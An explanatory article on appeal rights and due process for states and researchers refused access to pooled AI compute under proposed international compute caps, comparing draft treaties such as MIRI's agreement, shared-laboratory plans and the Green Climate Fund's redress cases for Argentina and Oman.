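# Appeals and due process for applicants denied pooled AI compute

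## Screening, refusal and appeal

A pooled compute facility is AI computing hardware that several states share and run under common rules. Applicants would submit a workload, which is the computing job they want to run, such as training a new model, fine-tuning an existing one (training it further for a narrower purpose) or testing what a model can do. Staff would approve, restrict or refuse the job. Appeals and due process rules would let a refused state or researcher learn why, respond, and have someone else review the decision. These rules matter most where the facility operates under a global cap on AI computing, because a refused applicant may have no other lawful way to run the job.

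### Why a cap leads to shared machines

Compute is the processing power needed to train or run an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states could build a "pause button" for AI, treats the total number of operations in training as a key determinant of what a large model can do. That total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the job reaches, and the running time in seconds. For example, a thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty days at 40% of capacity.

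Much of the case for capping the size of training runs is that a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, while nobody can examine a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The other reasons are practical. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, point out that chips are physical and easy to detect, that cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they host, and that every kind of AI needs computing power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more guarded. They call the size of a training run "sometimes a proxy for risk", and they use it partly because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support a better test.

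Draft treaties to cap compute go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a fuller version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. It would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The month on a thousand chips described above would reach the upper limit, and a month on ten chips would reach the approval threshold.

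Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²³ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in three years, below the level at which they would require approval. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time; Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. Either way, a job that was lawful one year could need permission the next, and someone would have to judge whether it was safe, since its size alone would not settle that.

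A cap also affects who has access to compute. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, large groups of chips could exist only in monitored facilities, so a state or university without one would have to borrow time on someone else's. Many would be in that position, since Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. A state that gives up the right to build its own machines will want something in return, and Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure, for permitted uses, among the benefits that could persuade reluctant governments to join. Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to describing a shared system, in a footnote about a "compute bank" that users would reach remotely, with the operators monitoring how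 much they used and for what.

All of this is a proposal. As of December 2026 there is no global cap, so no pooled facility operates under one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology, places international schemes at the "conceptual or early negotiation stage" and notes that they depend on metering and verification tools that are not yet fit for the purpose.

A cap is not much closer than it was a few months ago. Over the summer, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable, according to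 Hsiao (2026), *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for a slower pace but calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a detailed plan for slowing down without a shared machine. Companies would keep their chips but use more of them for other work, and in the worked example, research on making AI more capable drops from 66% of a company's compute to 20%.

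Pooling without a cap has more momentum. Abecassis and colleagues want middle-sized economies to combine their machines to compete with the two leaders. Two researchers, Avinash Kothuri and Haakon Huynh, proposed a $23,000 project on the funding site Manifund to draft a legal and institutional framework for multinational pooling, which suggests how early the work is. In July 2026, 29 states signed the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives only the general aims of cooperation and shared benefit, but a policy summary, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, mentions a fund for computing infrastructure in developing countries. An applicant rejected by one of these schemes could still rent chips commercially if it had the money. Under a cap,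 a rejected applicant could not do this for a workload large enough to need approval.

### Four grounds for refusal

A facility could turn down an applicant for being ineligible. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only countries that comply with international safeguards be allowed to import the most advanced chips, and a shared facility could apply the same test. An applicant refused on this ground could, at least in principle, become eligible by signing up to the safeguards or complying with them.

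Some good proposals will have to wait because the number of chip-hours in a quarter is limited. Reviewers may turn down other proposals because they think the science is weak, in which case the applicant can improve the design and try again. Both situations are familiar to people who have applied for telescope time or a research grant.

A screening decision is the facility's decision to approve, restrict or refuse a workload because of the danger it may pose. Appeals against screening decisions are harder to decide than other appeals because the reviewer has to assess a forecast. A reviewer can look up whether the booking calendar was full, but must rely on expert opinion to judge whether a model that hasn't been trained yet would help someone attack a power grid. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces particularly dangerous abilities.

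Establishing what a job is takes some work. Dean and Larsen would have companies log each workload by its type, user, model, data, chip type and chip-hours, and a pooled facility would presumably ask for much the same on its application form, which an applicant could falsify. Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to identify a job from outside signs such as power consumption when a capable state is trying to hide it, and easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code. Their survey also describes rerunning part of the declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. A dispute about danger can therefore involve separate disagreements about whether the job is what the applicant declared and whether a job of that sort is too risky to run, and evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the other.

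The reason a facility gives for refusing an application may not be the real one. Suppose a university asks for 50,000 chip-hours to fine-tune a biology model on data about viruses. The screeners fear that the model could help someone make a weapon, but they prefer not to say so because the explanation might also help that person. Instead, they write that there are no free hours until spring. The university waits, reapplies and gets the same letter. If it appeals, the reviewer sees that the booking calendar is full and dismisses the case without anyone having examined whether the model was dangerous.

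A facility could also make the opposite substitution, labelling a rival's harmless job a security risk in order to favour a powerful member, because a claim of danger attracts secrecy and deference that a claim about scheduling does not. The most obvious check is to compare what happened to other applicants. If similar jobs that arrived later got their hours, scheduling was not the reason for the refusal. But that comparison requires the facility's allocation records, which would not be in the refused applicant's file.

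### What due process would consist of

Due process is the fair treatment an authority owes someone before, and sometimes after, it decides against them. Legal systems differ on the details. For an applicant whose workload is refused, the main parts would be notice, reasons, a chance to answer, an impartial decision-maker, a time limit and a remedy.

Notice means the applicant learns that a refusal is coming or has happened, which workload it covers, and where and by when to object. An applicant who hears nothing, or whose application stays "under consideration" for a year, has not received notice. A statement of reasons explains why the facility refused. It has to be specific enough for the researcher to respond to, so it should identify the third training dataset as the problem, for example, rather than cite only "security concerns". The researcher then knows what to defend or remove. The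 chance to answer is most useful before the decision becomes final, because many objections to a workload may be easy to fix, for example by dropping a dataset or agreeing that the finished model will never leave the facility.

It would be difficult for a body jointly owned by states to hear appeals impartially. Most people with the expertise to judge a frontier training run work for a small number of companies and governments, some of which will compete with the applicant. At a minimum, whoever hears the appeal should not have made the refusal and should not take instructions from a state with an interest in the result.

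Time limits matter more here than in most administrative disputes. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds in a year. An applicant who wins after twelve months may find that others have already run the experiment with a third of the compute. If the facility gave the hours to somebody else during the appeal, winning also helps little unless the facility must find replacement hours.

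### What a review body can examine and order

The review body is the official, panel or court that re-examines the refusal. Two features of its mandate largely determine what an applicant can hope to gain from an appeal.

An appeal body may be allowed to review the procedure behind a refusal or its merits. A procedural review covers whether the facility followed its own rules and a fair process, including whether the full committee voted and whether the university got to see the objection and respond. A merits review covers whether the decision was right on the facts. In the virus case, that means determining whether the model really would help someone build a weapon. Lawyers with no training in biology can conduct a procedural review competently, but a merits review requires scientists and access to everything the screeners saw.

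Procedural review usually ends in a remand, an order or recommendation that the original decision-maker decide again. The facility can then hold the missing vote, send the missing letter and lawfully refuse a second time. A remand can still be worth having, because it forces the screeners to consider the answer they ignored, and some of them may change their minds. Merits review avoids the second refusal if the review body can substitute its own decision for the facility's. Member states may not want to grant that power, because it would let a few outsiders authorise a training run that the facility's own experts believe to be dangerous. If the experts were right, reversing the ruling later would not remove the abilities the model had gained.

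The other feature is whether the result is binding. The facility must comply with a binding ruling, but after a recommendation, the facility or the governments above it make the final decision. The two features are independent, so a body might examine the science in depth but only be able to advise, or it might issue binding rulings but only on missed deadlines. An applicant who is told only that "an independent appeal is available" therefore knows very little about what the appeal can achieve.

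So far, nobody has had much reason to settle such questions. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training begins. The survey covers technical means of enforcement, such as chip tracking and inspections, and excludes the institutions that would resolve disputes.

### States and researchers

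An applicant first needs standing, which is the right to bring a particular complaint or appeal. Standing differs greatly between states and researchers.

A state that joined a compute treaty might have a right to access under it, and could then argue that a refusal broke the treaty. Its case would be much stronger if the treaty said "each party shall have access" than if it said "the parties will seek to provide access", which would support only a complaint at the next meeting. Outside any appeal procedure, a state can also retaliate in another field, withhold its contribution, or threaten to leave. The threat to leave has force because, as Scher and colleagues argue, a halt works only if it extends to every country, so each departure weakens the agreement for those who stay.

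But that leverage is very uneven. Leaving would expose a state to the export controls that Scher and colleagues plan for countries outside their agreement, and possibly to sanctions. Governments with large stocks of chips and an industry of their own could bear this best, and they least need a shared facility. A small state with no data centre would lose its only legal access to large-scale computing if it left, so a formal appeal may be its main protection.

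A researcher usually has no treaty right, since treaties create obligations mainly between states. Suing in a national court may not help either, because international organisations commonly have immunity there. The researcher can still ask a government to take up the claim, which international lawyers call diplomatic protection, but governments are generally free to refuse. They may not want to strain relations over one laboratory, or they may have voted for the screening rule that led to the refusal. A treaty could avoid this problem by giving individual applicants standing of their own. Without it, a researcher whose own government first raised concerns about the workload would have no one to bring the appeal.

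## What AI treaty and shared-compute proposals offer a refused applicant

Scher and colleagues drafted their proposal as a treaty of fifteen articles, so readers can trace how it would handle a refusal. The draft would leave chips with their owners and would not create a pooled facility. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored data centre, and owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into someone else's building and use them remotely. Pooling appears in a single line about "pooled resource mechanisms", in an appendix on how states might build up to the full agreement. The approval rules would still cover a shared machine, because they apply to a training run wherever it takes place.

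### From application to refusal

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints and can recall.

Training runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, and those above 10²⁴ are banned. The rules count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not make a run look smaller by using less precise arithmetic. Fine-tuning has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models already exceed the main 10²⁴ limit, and since many of them are free to download, the most a treaty can do is stop people from modifying them heavily.

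Suppose a Brazilian institute wants to train a climate model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Article VIII permits and encourages climate modelling research, but the run still needs approval because Article IV bases that requirement on the amount of computation, regardless of subject.

Brazil, rather than the institute, would report the run to the Technical Body before it started, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the Technical Body's staff do not get sufficient access to the data, they can deny the run at their discretion. An applicant can often fix that by giving them that access. Scher and colleagues expect some datasets to contain health records, trade secrets or classified material, and would protect them by logging access and forbidding copying. But an institute that had borrowed its data from a hospital might have no right to show it to foreign officials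 even with those protections.

Inspectors also check that the code uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the Technical Body's list of approved techniques. The draft separately restricts research into better training methods, and each member state would have to punish such research under its own law. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in a training run as evidence of restricted research. So although the whitelist check seems the easiest ground to contest, because a method is either on the list or not, an institute that defended its refused application by explaining how its new method worked could be supplying evidence for a prosecution.

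Researchers and organisations unsure where restricted research begins may want to ask the Technical Body's Research Controls division before starting work. The division answers such questions and can redraw the boundary at their request. However, it deals with categories of research, and a favourable answer would not count as approval for a training run.

Finally, two inspectors, one representing the United States and the other China, must be physically present at the facility, and both must approve in writing before training starts. Either may withhold approval or require changes. Article IV doesn't list grounds for withholding approval, set a deadline or require the inspectors to explain their decisions. If the American inspector declined to sign, the institute could not tell whether the inspector objected to a dangerous model or to a competitor of an American forecasting company. Even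 after approval, the Technical Body can pause a run that shows worrying abilities until it considers the run safe.

Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later. Those annexes could include rules on refusals, but the draft provides for annexes only on other subjects, such as the definition of an AI chip and the details of monitoring.

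Carve-outs would make approval easier for some applicants. The Director-General may create them for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that seem safe, but either the United States or China may veto them. A carve-out can allow a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, or give smaller runs a presumption of approval, so that the Technical Body would need a reason to refuse them. The presumption binds the Technical Body, but Article IV leaves open whether the two inspectors could still refuse to sign, so it is unclear how much the presumption would help an applicant.

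The institute could also shrink the training run. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and 16 H100s can reach that limit in about a week with low-precision arithmetic, but the climate model would get only about 3% of the computation its designers wanted. Going over the limits without permission would be far riskier, because Article II presumes that anyone who does so is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. Article XII then allows other states to respond with sabotage, seizure of the chips or, as a last resort, military force.

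### Article XI as a route of appeal

Article XI, on dispute resolution, is the only part of the draft that resembles an appeal. Brazil could use it as a Party to the agreement, but the institute could not. A state, the "Concerned Party", starts the process by notifying another, the "Requested Party", and sending the complaint to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The Requested Party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the Concerned Party can ask the Council to help adjudicate. The Council may then have the Technical Body compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

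Whether a refusal fits this procedure depends on who refused. The inspectors act for the United States and China, so Brazil could name one of those governments as the Requested Party. Article XI covers concerns about how the agreement is working, including "ambiguous situations", and a complaint need not allege a violation. But Brazil would have trouble winning, because either inspector may withhold approval and the draft sets no criteria for doing so. It is hard to see what rule a refusal could break. The most useful result might be the five-day clarification, which is the closest thing in the draft to a statement of reasons, though a government could meet the requirement with one vague sentence.

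The procedure fits a refusal by the Technical Body less well. The Technical Body is not a Party, so there is no government to acknowledge the complaint or clarify anything, and the two time limits do not apply. Brazil could argue that the refusal raises a concern about the agreement's implementation and go straight to the Council. The Council might accept that argument, but Article XI does not oblige it to.

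Either way, the United States and China end up deciding the case. If the American inspector caused the dispute, the United States would help judge it. The Council needs consensus for "proactive" decisions, which the draft doesn't define, but because it has only two members, even a majority vote would require both to agree. If they disagree, the refusal stands, so the government responsible for it could block the challenge, much as a losing government can block a final ruling at the World Trade Organization.

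Brazil might not gain much from winning, either. For a proven violation, Article XI lists extra monitoring or restrictions, the surrender of AI hardware, sanctions, and a recommendation that states take the forcible measures in Article XII. These are all ways to stop a state from doing something dangerous with AI, and they don't include ordering an inspector to sign or sending an application back for reconsideration.

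The veto clause in Article III may offer more, because it lets each Council member veto the Technical Body's decisions. Read literally, it would let the United States or China cancel a refusal over data access on its own, without a hearing, but neither could cancel the other's refusal to sign. Brazil's most practical course would be to lobby both governments, which a small state with little to offer them would struggle to do.

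Leaving the agreement would not help a state that wants computing power. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still use force against it afterwards if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. A state that stays can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but may reject, and can attend a review conference every three years. Both are ways to change a bad rule, but they are much too slow to help an applicant that has been refused compute for a particular training run.

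Individuals have direct access to the coalition only as whistleblowers. Article X gives them confidential reporting channels, protection from retaliation and, if they need it, asylum. A researcher could use those channels to report a forbidden training run, but not to contest a refusal of their own proposed run.

### The case for speed and central control

Scher and colleagues believe a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. On that view, a mistaken approval is far worse than a mistaken refusal, so one would expect a lopsided procedure. They also keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly as the technology changes. They give the United States and China the controlling positions because those countries lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. They say the draft centralises "only those few functions which must be centralized".

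Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines in Article XI are short enough to persuade a government that suspects another of cheating to wait for a ruling before attacking the other's data centres. They adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but halved its ten-day limit for answering a request for clarification, and they think five days may still be too long. Article XI is thus designed for a state that accuses another of doing too much with AI, which explains why it suits a refused applicant badly.

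These are good reasons for making the first decision quickly and giving both powers a say in it, but weaker reasons for having no review afterwards. A job that has not started poses no danger while someone re-examines the refusal, so the delay harms only the applicant. In their notes on amending the agreement, Scher and colleagues worry that "overzealous actors" could impose pointless restrictions if left unchecked. They also suggest narrow powers and transparency as safeguards against governments that abuse their new authority. Both safeguards would apply naturally to individual refusals.

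The harder problem is political, because the draft depends on each power being sure that nothing gets past its own inspector. Neither is likely to accept a review body that could overrule its inspector and order a run to proceed. A body that could only demand reasons or ask the inspector to reconsider would weaken that assurance much less.

### Other plans for treaties and licences

Under some earlier plans, outside developers could not have applied for pooled compute at all. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several in which one international laboratory would do all of the most advanced work. In a 2023 version of the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, only the consortium could develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. A similar plan for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory set that threshold at 10²³ FLOP and banned everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.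 A university that wanted to run an experiment above the threshold could at most ask the laboratory to run it, and a refusal would be a decision about the laboratory's own research programme.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof, which would shape any appeal on the merits. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed that version of MAGIC, want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Righetti assumes that governments will need evidence of danger before they step in, and suggests tests persuasive enough to supply it, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, an applicant could lose without anyone having shown that the model was dangerous. The applicant would also struggle to find evidence of safety. The UK's AI Security Institute warned in 2024 that tests could not certify AI systems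 as safe, and before a training run there is no model to test.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that large training runs need advance approval from national regulators, as some high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches already do. The developer might submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and get comments on it from independent assessors. That would give an applicant a chance to answer objections before the decision. A regulator that was still unsure about a finished model could ask for more tests, further training or stronger safeguards instead of refusing its release.

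Other proposals would enforce refusals through the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* includes offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. An applicant might learn of a refusal when the licence failed to arrive, unless the rules also required notice.

The 2026 survey by Koopmanschap and Barten is a poor guide to how common appeal rights are. It excludes proposals that discuss institutional design but lack detailed enforcement measures, and these are the most likely to address complaints.

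### Shared laboratories

Plans for shared laboratories offer more access than the treaties do. The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues would give members of the partnership "guaranteed, cheap access to jointly-developed models". This guarantee covers only finished models, so members would have no stated right to chip-hours for their own training jobs. The blueprint also suggests scaling access to what each member contributes.

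Abecassis and colleagues warn that foreign suppliers can restrict, degrade or cut off a country's AI services, but their blueprint has no procedure for a member that the partnership itself turns away, and no provision on appeals or disputes. They rely instead on members' differing interests, which they argue would make a policy of "blanket withholding" hard to keep up. That may be true of a policy that hurts many members at once, but it offers little protection to a single unpopular state, and less to a single researcher. They also want to avoid the lengthy consensus processes that have slowed other multinational projects, so any appeal stage would have to be quick.

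*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how a laboratory would choose its work. The paper, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. An applicant would spend three months refining a proposed research programme with a panel of independent experts. The panel would then recommend whether the leadership should approve the programme, and suggest improvements. The applicant would therefore hear most objections in time to address them.

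Participation in an approved programme would still be restricted. The leadership would assign each programme to a lower or upper security tier, and upper-tier programmes would admit very few outside collaborators. Full member states would have access to both tiers and partial members only to the lower one. A state that seriously broke the rules could lose its membership or its access to sensitive technology. The laboratory could turn away companies, even from full member states, if they had "concerning ties to non-trusted governments" or appeared on European sanctions lists. A company might well want to dispute such a finding, which could rest on a mistake of fact or on intelligence withheld from the company.

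The chapter on governance gives no one the job of hearing such a complaint. The expert panel answers to the Director of Research, who appoints it. A board of member states sits above the leadership, but it deals with strategy and has no formal external oversight. Petropoulos and colleagues keep the board out of daily decisions because governments might otherwise steer money towards their own industries, but this would also prevent a government from correcting an unfair refusal.

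The proposed legal form may matter more to applicants than anything in that chapter. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies, because it can hire flexibly, take money from many sources and start quickly. An earlier one, the supercomputing partnership EuroHPC, was running ten months after it was proposed. The EU's courts can generally review a decision that an EU body addresses to a particular company or person, so a company turned away over its alleged foreign ties might be able to sue even if the laboratory had no appeal process of its own.

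## The Green Climate Fund and states refused money from a shared fund

The Green Climate Fund, which serves the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, pays for projects in developing countries that cut emissions or prepare for a changing climate. Its Board decides which proposals to fund and has 24 members, half from developed countries and half from developing ones. If the Board refuses a developing country's proposal, the country can ask the Independent Redress Mechanism, an office within the Fund, to review the decision. None of the compute proposals offers states a comparable review. The Fund's procedure is the closest existing one to what a state would need if a pooled compute facility refused its workload.

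The comparison is limited because a country refused a grant may find the money elsewhere, whereas a facility under a cap might be the only lawful source of compute. Board members also argue about cost and need, so they have much less reason to hide their objections than someone who objects for fear of a dangerous model.

### What a refused country has to show

The Green Climate Fund's *Procedures and Guidelines of the Independent Redress Mechanism* (2019) allow only a developing country to request reconsideration. The country files through its National Designated Authority, the government office that deals with the Fund, or another body it authorises. The organisation that would run the project and the people it would help cannot file on their own, although people harmed by a funded project have a separate right to complain. If a compute facility copied this rule, a university would have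 to persuade its government to bring the case.

The refusal must come from the Board and concern a specific project. The country must also identify a Board-adopted policy or procedure that the Fund failed to follow, supply evidence, and explain how the failure could have led to the refusal. A country cannot get a review just because it thinks the Board underrated its project. The review is procedural, but it can involve substance because some of the Fund's policies cover matters such as which projects may receive loans.

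A country cannot challenge a refusal caused by "lack of available resources". This seems reasonable, since no reviewer can create money that the Fund does not have. A compute facility might be tempted to adopt the same exclusion, but its screeners could then end an appeal by blaming a full booking calendar, as in the virus example, unless the review body checked whether this was true.

The country has 60 days to file from the day the Fund's staff send notice of the refusal. It must also confirm that the accredited entity, the organisation approved to run the project, would still run it if the Fund granted the money.

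The Mechanism then has 5 days to acknowledge the request and another 30 to decide whether it is eligible. An eligible request leads to 90 days of talks with the country, the Fund's staff and others involved in the project. If the talks produce a resolution, the Mechanism reports it to the Board within 21 days. If they fail, the Mechanism has 60 days to investigate and recommend, with reasons, whether the Board should reconsider. An unresolved request can take 185 days to reach the Board, or 245 from the original notice if the country uses its whole filing period. The Mechanism can also extend the stages.

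The Board must then consider the Mechanism's report, but it only "may consider the request" itself. The procedures set no deadline for the Board and do not require it to explain a second refusal. If it agrees to fund the project, the staff resume processing the proposal; otherwise the Mechanism closes the case. In 2019 the Board asked for guidance on handling these reports, and the Green Climate Fund's *Guidelines to facilitate Board consideration of IRM reports* (2021) is a draft of that guidance. The Board has had little occasion to use any guidance, because neither of the two known requests is known to have reached it.

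The Mechanism is independent of the staff who process proposals, but its head reports to the Board, which also approves its budget of about $3.1 million a year. The Mechanism therefore reviews the decisions of the body that funds it. This is still better for applicants than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would judge disputes about their own inspectors.

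### Argentina withdraws, 2018

Argentina had asked for $22.1 million for project FP057, which would have helped about 5,750 families in the north of the country. The Fund had invited proposals of this type in 2016 because it wanted national and local bodies to choose more of the projects. Its staff and its independent technical panel both recommended approval.

Bose (2017) reports in *GCF Board approves 11 funding proposals, with no consensus on 2 others* that Josceline Wheatley, the British member, objected to Argentina's project at the Board's October 2017 meeting in Cairo. Wheatley argued that the request did not reflect Argentina's economic situation and that parts of the project would earn revenue. The Board could approve projects only by consensus, so this objection was enough to stop the project. The Italian member also had serious concerns but chose not to block it. A $44.5 million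 project in Paraguay failed at the same meeting for similar reasons.

Several members from developing countries thought the British objection had no basis in the Fund's rules. During the meeting, Zaheer Fakir of South Africa pointed out that the Fund's founding document does not mention "middle-income" countries. Argentina could have used that point to argue that the Board had applied a test it had never adopted.

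Argentina received formal notice on 28 November 2017, eight weeks after the meeting, and filed its request on 26 January 2018. The procedures then in force were interim ones that the Green Climate Fund's Board had adopted at its thirteenth meeting, in the decision *Funding proposals*. The Board had asked for detailed procedures by its sixteenth meeting, but they came only at its twenty-second, in February 2019. Meanwhile, the Mechanism tested Argentina's request against the eligibility criteria in its terms of reference.

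According to the Independent Redress Mechanism's *Closure Report* (2018), Argentina twice asked for and received more time to supply information. On 22 March it withdrew its request to the Mechanism, saying that it would adjust the project and take it back to the Board. The Mechanism closed the case the same day without deciding whether the request was eligible.

The withdrawal was probably sensible. Even a favourable recommendation would have returned the same project to the Board, where any one member could block it again, while revising the project might have removed the objection. But it also meant that nobody ruled on whether Board members could oppose funding because of a country's income, and the same argument arose again eight years later.

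### Oman files, 2026

Oman wanted a grant for SAP052, a national early warning system for extreme weather that the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) would run. An earlier version of the proposal was on the Board's agenda for July 2025. The GCF Observer Network, which represents civil society, Indigenous peoples and local communities, said in its *Intervention on SAP052* (2025) that it had heard at one point that the Board would not discuss the proposal, even though it had been public for weeks. When the proposal returned in October under a new title, the network said it was "troubled and disappointed" at how the Fund had treated it.

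By then the Board could vote when it failed to reach consensus, a change that Wheatley had called for in 2017. Oman's project received 18 votes in favour and 5 against, and failed. The Green Climate Fund's *Consideration of funding proposals* records that another project passed at the same meeting with 18 in favour, 2 against and 3 abstentions. Oman's project would apparently have passed with the same 18 votes if three of the five members who opposed it had abstained. A non-binding recommendation from the Mechanism could therefore matter, since it would have to persuade only a few members.

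Oman gave two grounds in its letter to the Mechanism, *Request for Reconsideration of Funding Decision* (Al-Balushi, 2026). The first is that the refusal would in effect force Oman to take a loan. The Fund's investment framework allows loans only for activities that earn revenue, and a public warning system earns none. The second is that some members appear to have opposed a grant because Oman is a high-income country. The Fund's founding document makes all developing countries in the climate convention eligible for its money, and Al-Balushi argues that the Board has never adopted an income test for grants. Oman offered to pay a larger share of the cost itself.

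Neither argument is certain to succeed. A rule against lending for a project does not oblige the Fund to offer a grant instead, because the Board can decline to fund the project. A country may be eligible for money from the Fund without being entitled to it for a particular project. The Mechanism would have to decide whether the members who voted no were exercising judgement, which the policies allow, or applying a rule that the Board had never adopted.

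The Mechanism found the request eligible on 4 May 2026. The most useful part of the Independent Redress Mechanism's *Request for Reconsideration Eligibility Determination* (2026) for a compute facility is its treatment of the resources criterion. Some Board members had mentioned that the Fund's grant money was limited. The Mechanism read the record of the debate, found that members had also objected to the use of a grant and to UNIDO's suitability, and concluded that a lack of resources was not why Oman had been refused. A review body with the same access to a compute facility's deliberations could catch screeners who blamed the booking calendar for a refusal they had made on other grounds, if the real grounds appeared in the record.

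The Mechanism also applied a low threshold. It asked whether Oman had given a recognisable account of how a breach could have led to the refusal, and left for later whether a breach had occurred. It also had to decide whether Oman was a developing country, a term the Fund does not define. It accepted that Oman was one for the purpose of filing a request, because Oman had already received money from the Fund and had a National Designated Authority.

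Progress since then has been slow. The Mechanism moved its eligibility deadline from 4 March to 4 May so that it could obtain and study the final report of the October meeting, according to the Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Independent Redress Mechanism* (2026). The talks were then due to end on 2 August. The last known step in the case is the Independent Redress Mechanism's *Extension of time decision* (2026), dated 3 August, which extended the talks to 31 October without explaining why they needed longer.

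| Stage | Time allowed | Oman's request |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the request | 5 days | 4 days, to 2 February 2026 |
| Decide whether it is eligible | 30 days | 91 days, to 4 May |
| Look for a resolution | 90 days | 180 days, to 31 October as extended |
| Investigate and report to the Board | 60 days | 60 days, to 30 December if the talks failed and nobody extends the deadline again |
| Total | 185 days | 335 days |

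On that schedule, the Mechanism's report would be due fourteen months after the vote, and the Board would probably not discuss it until 2027. A weather warning system will be about as useful in 2027 as it would have been in 2025, although people in Oman will have gone without it until then. An AI experiment could lose most of its value over the same period, because competitors could by then repeat it with far less compute.

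### "Reasons, if any"

A country's request to the Mechanism must include the "reasons, if any" it has received for the refusal, which implies that it may have received none. In Oman's case, the Board's formal decision gives the vote count and states that the Board did not approve the project, so anyone who wants to know why has to look at what members said in the debate.

Oman had to write its case without the official account of that debate. It received notice of the refusal on 1 December 2025, so its time to file ran out at the end of January. The Green Climate Fund's *Report of the forty-third meeting of the Board* (2026) is dated 22 March. The Mechanism gave itself two more months to read the report.

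In Oman's letter, Al-Balushi writes that the decision "appears to rely" on Oman's income, and asks the Board to state the policy behind its refusal if it will not change its mind. The letter does not defend UNIDO, although the Mechanism later found that members had given UNIDO's suitability as one of their reasons. Oman may have known of that objection and thought it breached no policy. But it may also have left the objection unanswered because nobody had told Oman about it.

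Starting the 60 days when the applicant receives the reasons, instead of when it learns the result, would fix the timing, but it would not settle what counts as the reason when a group votes. In 2017 one member stopped Argentina's project and explained why in the meeting. The five who voted against Oman could each have had a different objection, and an answer that satisfied one might not have satisfied the others. A compute facility that decided by committee could ask every member who votes against a workload to record an objection, so that the applicant could respond to it and the review body could check it.

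A separate body, the Information Appeals Panel, hears appeals from people whom the Fund has refused information. Its members are the heads of the Fund's three independent units, which handle redress, evaluation and integrity. The chair serves for one year. The head of the Mechanism therefore sits on the panel as well as reviewing funding refusals. Nobody appealed to the panel between January and April 2026, while Oman was waiting for the meeting report needed for its request.

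The panel might help a country obtain a document the Fund is withholding, but it is less useful to a country whose refusal nobody has explained in writing. The rule that sets the 60-day limit also makes no exception for a country still waiting for documents. Still, a compute facility could adopt a separate appeal over information, so that an applicant could argue about how much the facility should disclose before having to argue about whether the workload was dangerous.

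### Why only two countries have asked

The Independent Redress Mechanism's *Reconsideration request* page lists requests from only Argentina and Oman. People affected by the Fund's projects, however, had brought 18 complaints by the end of 2025, seven of them that year, according to the Mechanism's *2025 IRM Annual Report* (2026). So the Mechanism has plenty of work, and at least some people outside governments know how to reach it.

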